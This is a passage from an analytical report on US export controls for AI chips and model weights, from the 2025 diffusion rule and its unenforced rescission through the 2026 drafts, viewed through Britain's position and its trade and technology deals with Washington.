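Chips sent to validated end users did not count against any country's allocation, so validated status avoided this problem. But national status could allow a company to install more chips in a given country than UVEU status. With 60,000 H100s at home, the company could have installed only about 4,500 in Poland as a UVEU. As a national validated end user, it could have installed 40,000 in early 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, however many it had at home, but it would have had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers and apply again for the next country.

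With either status, the company could not have trained a model above the 4E091 threshold in Poland. It could have run finished models there, and retrained a controlled model if the extra computation was no more than 25 per cent of that used in the original training.

### Before and after January 2025

The table compares the US rules that a British-owned company faced in December 2024 with those it would have faced under the diffusion rule.

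| Activity | December 2024 | Diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Buying H100s for use in Britain | No licence | AIA, with a signed certificate and no cap |
| Sending H100s to its own site in Poland or Brazil | No licence | Small-order exception, validated status or a licence |
| Sending H100s to its own site in Saudi Arabia | Licence with a presumption of approval, or advance approval of the data centre | Small-order exception, validated status or a licence |
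| Renting chips in Britain to a Swiss company to train a model above the threshold | No licence | Permission from BIS, if the chips came under AIA |
| Receiving the weights of a closed American model above the threshold | No licence | AIA, with secure storage |
| Selling similar weights, trained in Britain, to a Polish company | No licence | Licence with a presumption of denial |

Saudi Arabia is the only place in the table where the rule might have made things easier for a British company, since the small-order exception or a single UVEU approval could replace individual licences. Everywhere else, the company's position stayed the same or got worse. Tier 1 status was an advantage because others faced tighter limits.

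Tier 1 status gave British companies little advantage on small orders but a considerable one on very large orders. A Polish company that needed 1,000 H100s a year could import them under the small-order exception with about as much paperwork as a British one. But a British company could order 60,000 H100s for one cluster by signing a certificate, while ordinary licences allowed all of Poland about 50,000 over three years. An investor choosing a European site for a cluster of that size had a strong reason to prefer Britain to Poland, especially if the cluster was for training frontier models.

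Tier 1 status gave Britain no advantage over France, Germany, Ireland or the Netherlands, which were also in Tier 1 and were among its main European competitors for data centres. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, observes that the tiers divided the European Union's internal market.

The drawback was a larger American role in Britain's computing. Rhodium argues that by restricting chips everywhere and then granting exemptions, BIS gained leverage to make data centre companies track and report where they put the chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from another Washington think tank, similarly describes computing power as "tethered to U.S. regulatory oversight" wherever a company installs it. Both descriptions fit a UVEU better than a university, which would have signed one certificate and might never have dealt with BIS. But even the university depended on an exception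 that BIS could change without consulting Britain, as it did when it added the condition on chip designers one day after publishing the rule.

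## The objections to the rule and the announcement of May 2025 that it would be withdrawn

American companies attacked the rule before BIS had published it. On 5 January 2025 Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the software and cloud company Oracle, used the company's blog to criticise a draft. Nvidia condemned the final version later that month, and Microsoft asked for changes in February. By then the European Commission had objected too.

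Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order* quoted the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, as saying that the policy would protect national security "while ensuring controls do not stifle innovation". Analysts at American think tanks explained the reasoning in more detail, and most wanted to keep the rule's structure but repair parts of it. Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, written for the research organisation RAND, described computing power as the tool Washington could use to shape the spread of AI. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) called the rule a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American exports and gaining leverage over other governments. Some AI companies also publicly supported the rule, according to the law firm Steptoe.

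### Lost sales

Glueck (2025) wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 per cent. He gave no calculation, and the figure is hard to reconcile with where the chips were. Using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, CSIS estimated that the United States had more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity, and that the United States and Tier 1 together had more than three quarters. The other countries had less than a quarter, and most of them could still buy chips up to the caps.

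Few Tier 2 countries were close to their caps. CSIS valued an allocation of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, estimated in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) that Poland had about 5,000 advanced AI chips, mostly in universities and research centres. This was a tenth of its allocation, and PISM expected the rule to have only minor short-term effects on Poland. Carnegie thought the allocation was enough for most countries but expected India to reach the limit quickly.

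The losses would have fallen mainly on companies building in the fastest-growing markets. CSIS reported that Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have taken the company past the 7 per cent limit for a single Tier 2 country. Carnegie defended the rule's basic design but wanted to abolish that limit, which it considered redundant given the security standards and the 25 per cent limit for all Tier 2 countries combined.

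In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. The 50 per cent limit on chips abroad was therefore no great threat to it. Microsoft worried instead that customers in Tier 2 countries had begun to doubt it could supply the computing power they would need later. A bank choosing a cloud provider for the next decade cares about the limit it may meet in a few years, even if its country, like Poland, has used only a tenth of its allocation. The allocation would also have bought fewer chips as chips improved. By CSIS's conversion, 50,000 H100s equalled about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,000 of the GB300s that were to follow.

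### A push towards Chinese suppliers

Oracle and Microsoft both predicted that capped countries would turn to China. Microsoft compared the danger to China's rapid rise in 5G telecommunications equipment a decade earlier. Seven Republican senators made the same argument when they asked the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw the rule. *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), published by the think tank Brookings, likewise predicted that the rule would reduce demand for American designs and encourage countries to build computing systems without them.

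Defenders of the rule replied that China had too little to offer. CSIS judged that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, was one or two generations behind Nvidia in performance and manufacturing and could not fill the gap in the short term. Just Security agreed that the immediate incentives favoured American cloud companies and security standards, but thought the rule might strengthen the long-term incentive to find other suppliers.

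Much of this disagreement was about timing. *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), a comment that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) filed with BIS, argued that the coming years would decide which country led in AI. If so, a few years of dependence on Nvidia were worth some resentment later. CSIS accepted that this tradeoff might make sense if artificial general intelligence was two or three years away, but considered the rule too heavy-handed for keeping control longer than that.

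CSIS also doubted that Tier 2 countries had to choose between the United States and China. A group of them might build a modest AI industry, good enough to reduce their dependence on the United States. The exemption for published model weights gave them a reason to work with open models, to which China contributed the most. The rule could therefore have strengthened China's position in AI even if Huawei sold no more chips.

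### The burden on companies

Glueck's most detailed complaint was about the security standards for validated end users. He wrote that FedRAMP High existed to protect the American government's data, and that thousands of commercial data centres did not meet it and had no reason to. He also objected that BIS had consulted nobody and would give companies only 60 days to prepare. The published rule gave them 120 days and invited comments during that time, although BIS had already set the terms.

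Some of the companies' other criticisms did not match the published rule well. Glueck called the small-order exception almost meaningless because he thought its limits applied to whole countries, but the final rule gave each buyer its own allowance. He also complained that even the favoured countries had to accept American terms, including certificates and twice-yearly reports. A British buyer did have to sign a certificate, but only validated end users had to report twice a year. NVIDIA objected that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs, although the exception for gaming cards covered most of the world.

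Microsoft would have had to meet the security standards itself, and it asked the government to keep them. It also wanted BIS to drop the caps and have enough staff and money to process applications quickly. CSIS counted 19 requirements for universal validated end users but thought the large cloud companies would find many of them routine. That weakens Oracle's claim that the standards were unworkable. However, Microsoft's support was not disinterested, since standards that a very large company can afford also hold back its smaller rivals.

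Oracle proposed a narrower system in which the government would supervise data centres large enough to train frontier models and leave ordinary cloud services alone. Glueck argued that these sites use too much electricity to be hidden. The rule's defenders were also worried about much smaller shipments. CNAS wrote that smugglers were already supplying China and that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling. Carnegie described how smuggling appeared in South-East Asia after BIS extended its controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023. If BIS then restricted South-East Asia, the smugglers would probably move again. Unlike Oracle's proposal, a worldwide licence requirement would have left them no unregulated places to move to.

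Carnegie warned that a buyer could set up several shell companies to collect a large number of chips under the rule's small-order exception. It suggested cutting the yearly allowance to about 300 H100s, then doubling it each year for three years as chips improved. CNAS urged officials not to write rules that BIS lacked the capacity to enforce.

### Partners in the second tier

The rule put ten members of the European Union in Tier 1 and seventeen in Tier 2. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the seventeen, which were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all the countries that had joined since 2004. On the day BIS issued the rule, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a *Joint Statement* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk", and should be able to buy advanced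 chips without limits. They had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration and hoped for better from the next one.

In a European Parliament debate on 11 February, members argued that the tiers threatened the single market, within which goods and companies are supposed to move freely. Under AIA, for example, a German company could not move its own chips to Poland without permission from BIS. Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* reports that Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania also warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". The trade body DIGITALEUROPE (2025) added that the rule treated NATO allies unequally.

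Carnegie reported that India and Israel also complained. Smith had just announced a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centres in Warsaw beside the Polish prime minister when he wrote that Poland's leaders were asking why Washington had put their country in a lower tier.

The rule's defenders largely conceded this point. Carnegie considered the diplomatic harm serious and the risk of smuggling through these countries low. It recommended admitting the whole EU, Iceland, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group, and telling other governments that they could negotiate to join. CNAS acknowledged "substantial concern among international partners" and advised Washington to promote American AI abroad as well as restrict it.

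CSIS suggested that Washington may have made the omissions because it wanted partners whose re-export controls closely matched its own, and because it regarded parts of Eastern Europe as a diversion risk. CSIS did not think this explanation would satisfy anyone. Its analysts rejected the argument that the caps did little harm because few Tier 2 countries were serious contenders in AI. They wrote that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it that it may not try. They acknowledged that a few Tier 2 countries stood to gain, mainly in the Middle East and Central Asia, where every purchase had previously needed a licence.

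### What Britain said

Britain had no comparable grievance, and its government seems to have stayed out of the dispute. A brief web search of Hansard (the record of parliamentary debates), written answers and ministers' statements found no British position for or against the rule. The search did not cover the comments filed with BIS, so a British submission may exist.

It would have been understandable for Britain to stay silent. British companies could still buy as many chips as they wanted at home, so a protest would have risked a good position for a small gain, while public support for the rule would have irritated Poland and other partners. Britain was also outside the EU and represented only itself, whereas the Commission had to speak for seventeen aggrieved members.

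Parliament later discussed American power over British computing. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), a speaker pointed out that the United States could restrict Britain's access to chips through the foreign direct product rule. It could also put a British company on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence, and so cut it off from American cloud services and AI tools. Neither power depended on the tiers, so the loss of Tier 1 status did not leave British companies more exposed to the Entity List.

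### The options before the new administration

Trump officials said for months that they wanted to make the rule "stronger but simpler". In late April 2025 a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025), based on three unnamed sources, gave the first details, saying that officials were considering abolishing the tiers and requiring licences worldwide, with access depending on agreements between governments. Lutnick had said in March that he wanted to include export controls in trade talks, and such a system would have made chips a stronger bargaining tool. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, confirmed that some people were pressing to remove the tiers but called the plan "a work in progress". One source said officials might cut the small-order allowance from about 1,700 H100s to 500.

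The choice of replacement mattered more to Britain than the fate of the existing rule. A simple repeal would have restored the freedom Britain had in December 2024, and a revised set of tiers would almost certainly have kept it near the top. Worldwide licensing with separate agreements would have ended Britain's standing exception and required it to negotiate for access. It is unclear what Britain might have had to offer, but Carnegie gave examples of what Washington could demand from other governments, such as lower tariffs, more military spending and looser regulation of American technology companies.

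Carnegie thought that such a system would overwhelm the officials running it. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42, and had failed to conclude a broader agreement with the Emirati government. Dozens of simultaneous negotiations could hold up exports that nobody intended to stop.

Carnegie also considered a harsher policy of restricting exports to every country so that the United States could try to monopolise advanced AI. It argued that close allies could make this damaging for the United States. American companies needed the electricity available in Australia, Canada and Norway, and Japan and the Netherlands could relax their own controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Carnegie did not include Britain among its examples, and Britain has no control over chipmaking equipment comparable to that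 of the Netherlands or Japan.

On 8 May Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025) reported that the administration would not enforce the rule and was drafting a replacement. The replacement would probably centre on direct negotiations with countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Officials also meant to restrict Malaysia and Thailand, which they suspected of passing chips to China. Trump was due to begin a tour of the Middle East on 13 May. BIS called the Biden rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. Nvidia welcomed the news in a statement that already referred to the rule as "revoked", while Malaysia's trade ministry asked for clear and consistent policies.

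### The announcement of 13 May

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally announced that it would rescind the rule two days before the compliance date, in the press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The bureau said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, as the companies had argued. It also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", an objection the Tier 2 governments had raised.

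The release contains nothing about the 18 favoured countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" towards "trusted foreign countries" but did not name any or explain how a country would qualify. Britain could reasonably expect to be one of them, but it had no assurance of this and no indication of what the status would now include.

BIS changed the wording of the release within days. An early version, dated 12 May, stated that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission, and several law firms repeated that word. The version dated 13 May has "announced" instead. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted on 16 May that BIS had updated the text. "Announced" commits BIS to less than "initiated", which suggests a legal process already under way. Neither word means that the rule had already been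 rescinded, though Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department "has rescinded" it. BIS wrote in the same release that it "plans to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission" and will issue a replacement "in the future", but it set no date for either.

BIS published three guidance documents with the release, and they applied to British companies as much as to anyone else.

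- One warned that Chinese AI chips had probably been made in breach of US export controls, so that anyone who used them might commit a further breach. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* lists three Huawei chips that BIS presumed to be affected, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.
- Another concerned companies that train models for Chinese customers. If the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, BIS might add a foreign company to the Entity List even if it had broken no rule.
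- The last described signs that a customer might be diverting chips, such as a residential delivery address or a sudden rise in orders after October 2022.

The companies had argued that caps would drive buyers to China. The administration removed the caps and, on the same day, made the Chinese alternative legally risky with its warning about Huawei. Steptoe pointed out that the warning applied to any company in the world, even if no American was involved in the deal.

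### What an order not to enforce changes in law

A US agency amends a regulation by publishing another one in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, not by issuing a press release. The law firm Baker McKenzie therefore advised clients that the relevant provisions of the EAR "still remain unchanged". Kessler ordered BIS enforcement staff not to pursue violations of the diffusion rule, which reduced the risk of a penalty but did not change the rule's text.

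For most purposes the announcement was enough. Baker McKenzie concluded that it "appears to restore" the position before January 2025, so companies could ignore the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights but still had to comply with the 2022 and 2023 controls. Kirkland & Ellis reached the same conclusion with less hesitation. Baker McKenzie was right to be cautious, because it was predicting how BIS would behave.

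The duties formally became binding on 15 May, the compliance date. Under the rule's text, a seller sending an H100 to London the next day needed either a licence or a certificate from the buyer under AIA. A seller with neither was relying on Kessler's instruction, which he or a successor could cancel without any public procedure. The release did not promise that BIS would never pursue shipments made in the meantime, though a company that shipped without a licence because of the regulator's public statement would have had a strong argument against a penalty.

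A cautious British buyer could remove this small risk by signing the certificate, since AIA was still in the regulations. A Polish university ordering 2,000 H100s could not do this, because the regulations still required a licence for part of its order. But British and Polish buyers were on equal terms again if they and their sellers were willing to trust the announcement.

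## Eighteen months with the rule unenforced and no replacement

By the end of October 2026, BIS had not issued the regulation it promised in May 2025. On 7 August 2026 the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, still contained the AIA exception exactly as BIS had left it on 16 January 2025, along with the worldwide licence requirement. BIS kept that requirement when it changed its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026, and Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) reminded clients that the most powerful chips remained subject to it.

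### What sellers could rely on

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, the audit office of Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send every new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to strike it down by a special procedure. Commerce had not sent the announcement to either house. It told GAO in January 2026 that the announcement only began the process of repeal, and that the order to staff not to enforce the diffusion rule only informed the public how Commerce would use its discretion.

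GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, accepted half of this. It found that the repeal was not yet a rule, because Commerce had taken none of the steps a repeal requires. The order not to enforce was a rule, because it was definite, applied to every exporter and changed what companies had to do in practice. Commerce had relied on a court test for when a company may sue an agency, but GAO considered that test irrelevant to Congress's oversight powers. GAO wrote that the diffusion rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce finishes its rulemaking.

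On that view, the instruction protecting exporters was itself legally defective. But the decision did not restore enforcement, and BIS restated its policy 19 days later. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions". The risk remained slight for a seller supplying a British-owned university, and an AIA certificate could still remove it.

The status of model weights was less certain. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out soon after the announcement that BIS had not specifically addressed the control on them. The order covered the whole rule, so it presumably covered weights, and a London laboratory could reasonably have sent a large closed model to a Polish customer. But the rule's text still required a US licence, which BIS would have presumptively refused, and the laboratory had no certificate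 to rely on.

### Did Chinese-owned companies need licences?

The order also halted enforcement of part of an older rule, which BIS seems not to have foreseen. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply AI chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* reports that this rule originally covered both classes of chip, 3A090.a and the weaker 3A090.b. In January 2025 BIS moved the part about the stronger class into the new worldwide requirement, which it stopped enforcing four months later.

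Read literally, this meant a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur or London could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence but still needed one for weaker chips. The gap existed only in countries that had faced no destination-based licence requirement before 2025, such as Malaysia and Britain. In Saudi Arabia or Vietnam, the 2023 controls still covered every buyer.

In late May 2026 an unsigned paper about the gap circulated in Washington, warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". Freifeld and Potkin, who saw a copy, reported for Reuters that BIS responded on Sunday 31 May, two days after the date on the paper. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the duty predated the diffusion rule and that the bureau's non-enforcement policy had therefore never covered it. The policy did not apply to chips for companies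 with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

BIS had the stronger argument about purpose. Nobody would deliberately decontrol the strongest chips while still controlling weaker ones, and law firms had advised in May 2025 that the 2023 controls survived. But the bureau had told its staff not to enforce the diffusion rule, and the requirement for the stronger chips now existed only in text from that rule. Hawkins reported for Bloomberg, in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, that administration officials spent the following week arguing over what their policy had been for the past year. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, an official said the agency was reviewing its records.

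The number of chips that went through the gap is unknown. One chip industry source told Freifeld and Potkin it was hundreds of thousands. Nvidia said it could not have shipped them because a separate letter from the Commerce Department already required it to obtain a licence. But that letter did not necessarily bind the companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers, and Bloomberg's *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (2026) described purchases of servers abroad as the possible route for firms such as Alibaba.

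BIS let genuine data centre operators go on using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice" and did not try to undo past sales, but it pointed exporters to its procedure for disclosing violations. *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggested that this might signal closer attention to old transactions. Alper (2026), in *Sens. Warren and Kim blast Trump*, reported that two Democratic senators, Warren and Andy Kim, called on the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify. Beijing also criticised the guidance, although lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that it was more a clarification than a new restriction.

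The guidance was mildly good news for British-owned buyers, because BIS had confirmed in a formal document, a year after the press release, that it was not enforcing the worldwide requirement against companies like them. But their sellers had a new reason to ask who owned them. The 2023 version of the duty applied only if the seller knew about the Chinese parent. The version BIS now enforced had no such condition, so a seller could be liable for an honest mistake about a London start-up's ownership.

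Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by Freifeld and Potkin, said the guidance left another gap open because chip factories such as Taiwan's TSMC no longer had to make extra checks that their customers were not fronts for Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster later said it was unclear whether the parts of the diffusion rule that restated earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

### What took the place of the tiers

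The guidance BIS issued with the withdrawal announcement distinguished between customers by their conduct rather than sorting countries into new groups, so a British customer had to pass the same checks as any other. Reed Smith (2025) noted that BIS wanted sellers to take particular care with data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, before counting the rest of the server, so a British university's cluster of 2,000 would have stayed well below that threshold, while an American cloud company's site near London with 20,000 would have exceeded it. The seller of a large system might ask for certificates about its use and evidence that the building could house it, but the guidance was advice on avoiding violations and did not require a licence.

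The administration negotiated its largest known deals with countries that the diffusion rule would have capped. During Trump's tour of the Middle East in May 2025, the United States announced chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In a letter to Lutnick the following month, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a reported limit of 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE and a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Five gigawatts is more than CSIS had expected all of Malaysia's data centres to have in 2027.

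The committee objected to counting chips because each generation is more powerful than the last. If the UAE bought only Nvidia's B200s, its half million chips a year would equal about 1.1 million H100s by CSIS's conversion, some 23 times its basic three-year allocation under the diffusion rule. This somewhat overstates the difference, since companies that BIS had validated could have built large sites outside the allocation. But those companies would have had to meet security standards that BIS had published for everyone, whereas governments negotiated the terms for the Gulf.

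Both Gulf countries agreed to invest in the United States, and Saudi Arabia had to give Washington assurances before it could buy advanced chips, according to a Reuters report by Alper and Nellis. The House committee went further, asking for strict security standards, a ban on Chinese chips and equipment in the data centres, and no access for Chinese companies or nationals, even over the internet.

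Senate Democrats objected instead that filling the Gulf's orders would push American start-ups down the queue for Nvidia's newest processor, which the company had warned was on backorder until the end of 2025. British customers were in the same queue, and freedom from licensing could not get them chips that their supplier had promised to other buyers.

Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if "an approved American data centre operator" ran them and an approved American company also ran the cloud service, the Malay Mail (2025) reported in July. Taken literally, this was stricter than Tier 1 status. Under AIA, a British university or cloud company could own and run its own cluster. Under Lutnick's conditions, an American company would have had to run it for them, which would have benefited the large American cloud companies with sites in Britain. BIS never wrote these conditions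 into a regulation, so they were not binding.

The AI Action Plan, the White House's policy programme of July 2025, combined export promotion with export control. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* lists the plan's main requests on chips as ways to verify their location, better monitoring for diversion, and closer alignment of allies' controls with American ones. The administration also set up the American AI Exports Program to sell complete AI systems abroad, including chips, models and applications. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the programme opened to proposals from groups of companies on 16 March 2026, ten months after the withdrawal announcement. The programme could help foreign customers find American suppliers, but it could not replace the standing legal permission that AIA had given to British buyers.

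### The drafts of 2025

The first reported replacement was narrow. According to the Bloomberg report carried by the Malay Mail, officials planned in July 2025 to repeal the diffusion rule formally and to require licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. The plan would have kept the 2022 controls on China and the 2023 controls on more than 40 other countries.

A British-owned company buying for a site in Britain would have needed no licence or certificate. The draft would have affected it only if it was building in Malaysia or Thailand, and even there companies based in the United States and friendly countries could have kept shipping without a licence for a few months. The draft did not deal with security at foreign data centres, and no regulation followed. Later in July, Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* reported that the administration might drop the idea of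 a replacement, which would have given Trump more room in trade talks with China.

On 31 July, the senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked Lutnick and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to preserve the old rule's incentives for companies to keep most of their frontier training capacity in the United States, along with strong security conditions for data centres abroad. The incentives could have affected Britain even under a rule that did not restrict British buyers, because an American company's chips in London would have counted as foreign capacity.

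By September the office that would have had to run any new licensing system was struggling to run the existing one. *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) reports, citing current and former officials, that licence approvals had almost stopped, with tens of thousands of applications waiting, and that export controls had become secondary to trade negotiations. A British company that needed no licence could ignore the backlog, but it would have had good reason to fear a rule that required one.

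### The draft of early 2026

That rule came close in the new year. On 26 February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office, which circulates planned regulations to other agencies. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that it would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. There was no favoured group of allies. The conditions depended mainly on the size of the order, and Alper and Nellis described them from a document they had seen:

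| Size of installation | Reported condition |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence, with an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented linking them into a cluster |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to Washington |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

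Fudan University's analysis adds that a buyer of more than 1,000 chips would probably have needed approval for the project before it could apply for a licence, and would have had to disclose commercially sensitive details such as the data centre's purpose.

The draft would have changed the rules even for small British buyers. A laboratory with 100 chips would have lost its exemption if it linked them together, which training a large model requires. A university ordering 2,000 H100s needed only to sign a certificate under AIA. Under the draft it would have needed a licence and probably advance approval, and if the second band began at 1,000 chips, the British government would have had to give the US government an undertaking about the university's computer. A British cloud company planning a cluster of 60,000 chips would have been in the same band. For a site of 200,000, Britain might have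 had to invest in American data centres, much as the Gulf states had agreed to do.

The draft was also looser than the diffusion rule in one respect, since the document did not mention model weights.

Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the draft could help stop diversion to China and make the largest AI computers more secure. But he thought the licence requirements were too broad and suspected that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies. The Commerce Department did little to remove that suspicion in its reply. It denied that it was returning to Biden's framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but said officials were discussing how to formalise the approach of the Middle East agreements.

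The strongest opposition came from inside the government. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's position on export controls or the administration's wish to encourage exports of American AI (*Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, 2026). An industry source called it "diffusion 2.0". Another administration official dismissed the draft as a very early set of ideas. That is hard to believe, because the text was 129 pages long, was in its sixth version, and had needed Lutnick's signature to leave his department.

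Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, a day after the deadline for other agencies to review it, and gave no reason. A former official told Freifeld of Reuters that the administration probably disagreed internally about how to combine AI leadership with national security. *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) also reports that people who had seen the draft found it "quite burdensome". Because BIS had never published the draft, withdrawing it did not change the law. British buyers remained in the position they had been in since May 2025, and the formal repeal of the diffusion rule, which officials had by then planned for ten months, was delayed again.

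The government's agenda of planned regulations still listed that repeal. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the entry, which describes rescinding "portions" of the diffusion rule and issuing a "more streamlined framework" for American AI technology abroad. An exporter could infer that some of the rule would survive, but not which parts.

### Access by negotiation

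In early November 2026 a British-owned company could still order any number of H100s for use in Britain without a licence, provided its seller trusted BIS not to enforce the diffusion rule. Polish and Brazilian companies could do the same in their own countries, so the advantage that Tier 1 status would have given Britain over them had disappeared. So had its advantage over the UAE, which could now expect more chips in a year than the rule's basic allocation would have allowed it in three.

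Washington had begun to seek money or investment in return for the licences it did require. The Gulf states offered investment. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the United States receiving a payment of 25 per cent. According to Axios, Trump saw chip exports as a bargaining tool in talks with other countries. Britain had so far escaped such bargaining over ordinary purchases because BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement against its companies. The March draft would have ended that. The White House said it objected to the draft because it would hold back American exports, and did not assure allies that a later version would treat them differently from other countries.

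## Britain's agreements with Washington and the chips it obtained after May 2025

Britain reached two agreements with the Trump administration in 2025, a trade deal in May and a technology deal in September. Neither contains a commitment on access to AI chips, so British buyers continued to rely on BIS not enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. A shortage of electricity held back Britain's largest projects far more than American export policy did.

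### The trade deal of May 2025

The Economic Prosperity Deal took effect on 8 May 2025, the day Bloomberg Law reported that Washington would not enforce the diffusion rule. Most of the deal concerns tariffs on goods such as cars, steel and beef. In the White House's *General Terms for the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2025), both countries "intend to cooperate" on the effective use of export controls, building on already closely aligned policies. The *Fact Sheet*, a summary from the Office of the US Trade Representative, uses the firmer "agreed to cooperate", but neither document mentions chips.

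This kind of cooperation is mainly something Washington wants from London. The German Marshall Fund's *The US-UK Economic Prosperity Deal* interprets the agreement as linking future tariff relief to shared approaches on American priorities, including export controls towards China. Britain might therefore earn lower tariffs through measures against diversion, similar to those that had helped countries qualify for Tier 1 access to chips under the diffusion rule.

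Another, more relevant clause commits the governments to identifying transactions that would bring their critical industries closer together, and to using "government policies, licenses, and programs" to support those transactions. A British official could cite this clause in support of a licence application for a data centre, but it does not specifically mention export licences or set any quantities.

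Both governments also recognised in the text that the deal is not legally binding, and either can end it by written notice.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The second agreement is a memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed it on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, Starmer's official country house, during Trump's state visit to Britain. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* mentions chips once, where it says the two governments intend to promote American and British AI exports "to offer the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". Since American companies design most of the chips, this amounts to a plan to promote their sales. It does not entitle British customers to buy chips.

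The governments also intend to work together on building AI infrastructure and to give researchers computing time through each country's existing national research resources. A British scientist might get time on an American supercomputer without anyone exporting a chip.

The memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits no money. Cooperation must stay within national law, so the US Export Administration Regulations continued to apply in full. Either side can withdraw in writing, and if they cannot agree on a date, withdrawal takes effect after 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security could also have withdrawn License Exception AIA, but until it published an amendment, sellers could rely on the exception for every shipment, which they could not do with the memorandum.

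The memorandum's third section also tied its start to "substantive progress" in putting the trade deal into effect. Three months later, Washington used this condition to suspend implementation. Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025), citing the Financial Times and Reuters, reported that American officials had grown frustrated with British digital regulation, food standards and rules on industrial goods. On 16 December Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, cited the third section and wrote that he hoped to resume work once Britain had made substantial progress on its trade commitments. Because this was a suspension, he did not have to give 180 days' notice.

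British companies could still order chips as before. The memorandum had given them no access that Washington could suspend.

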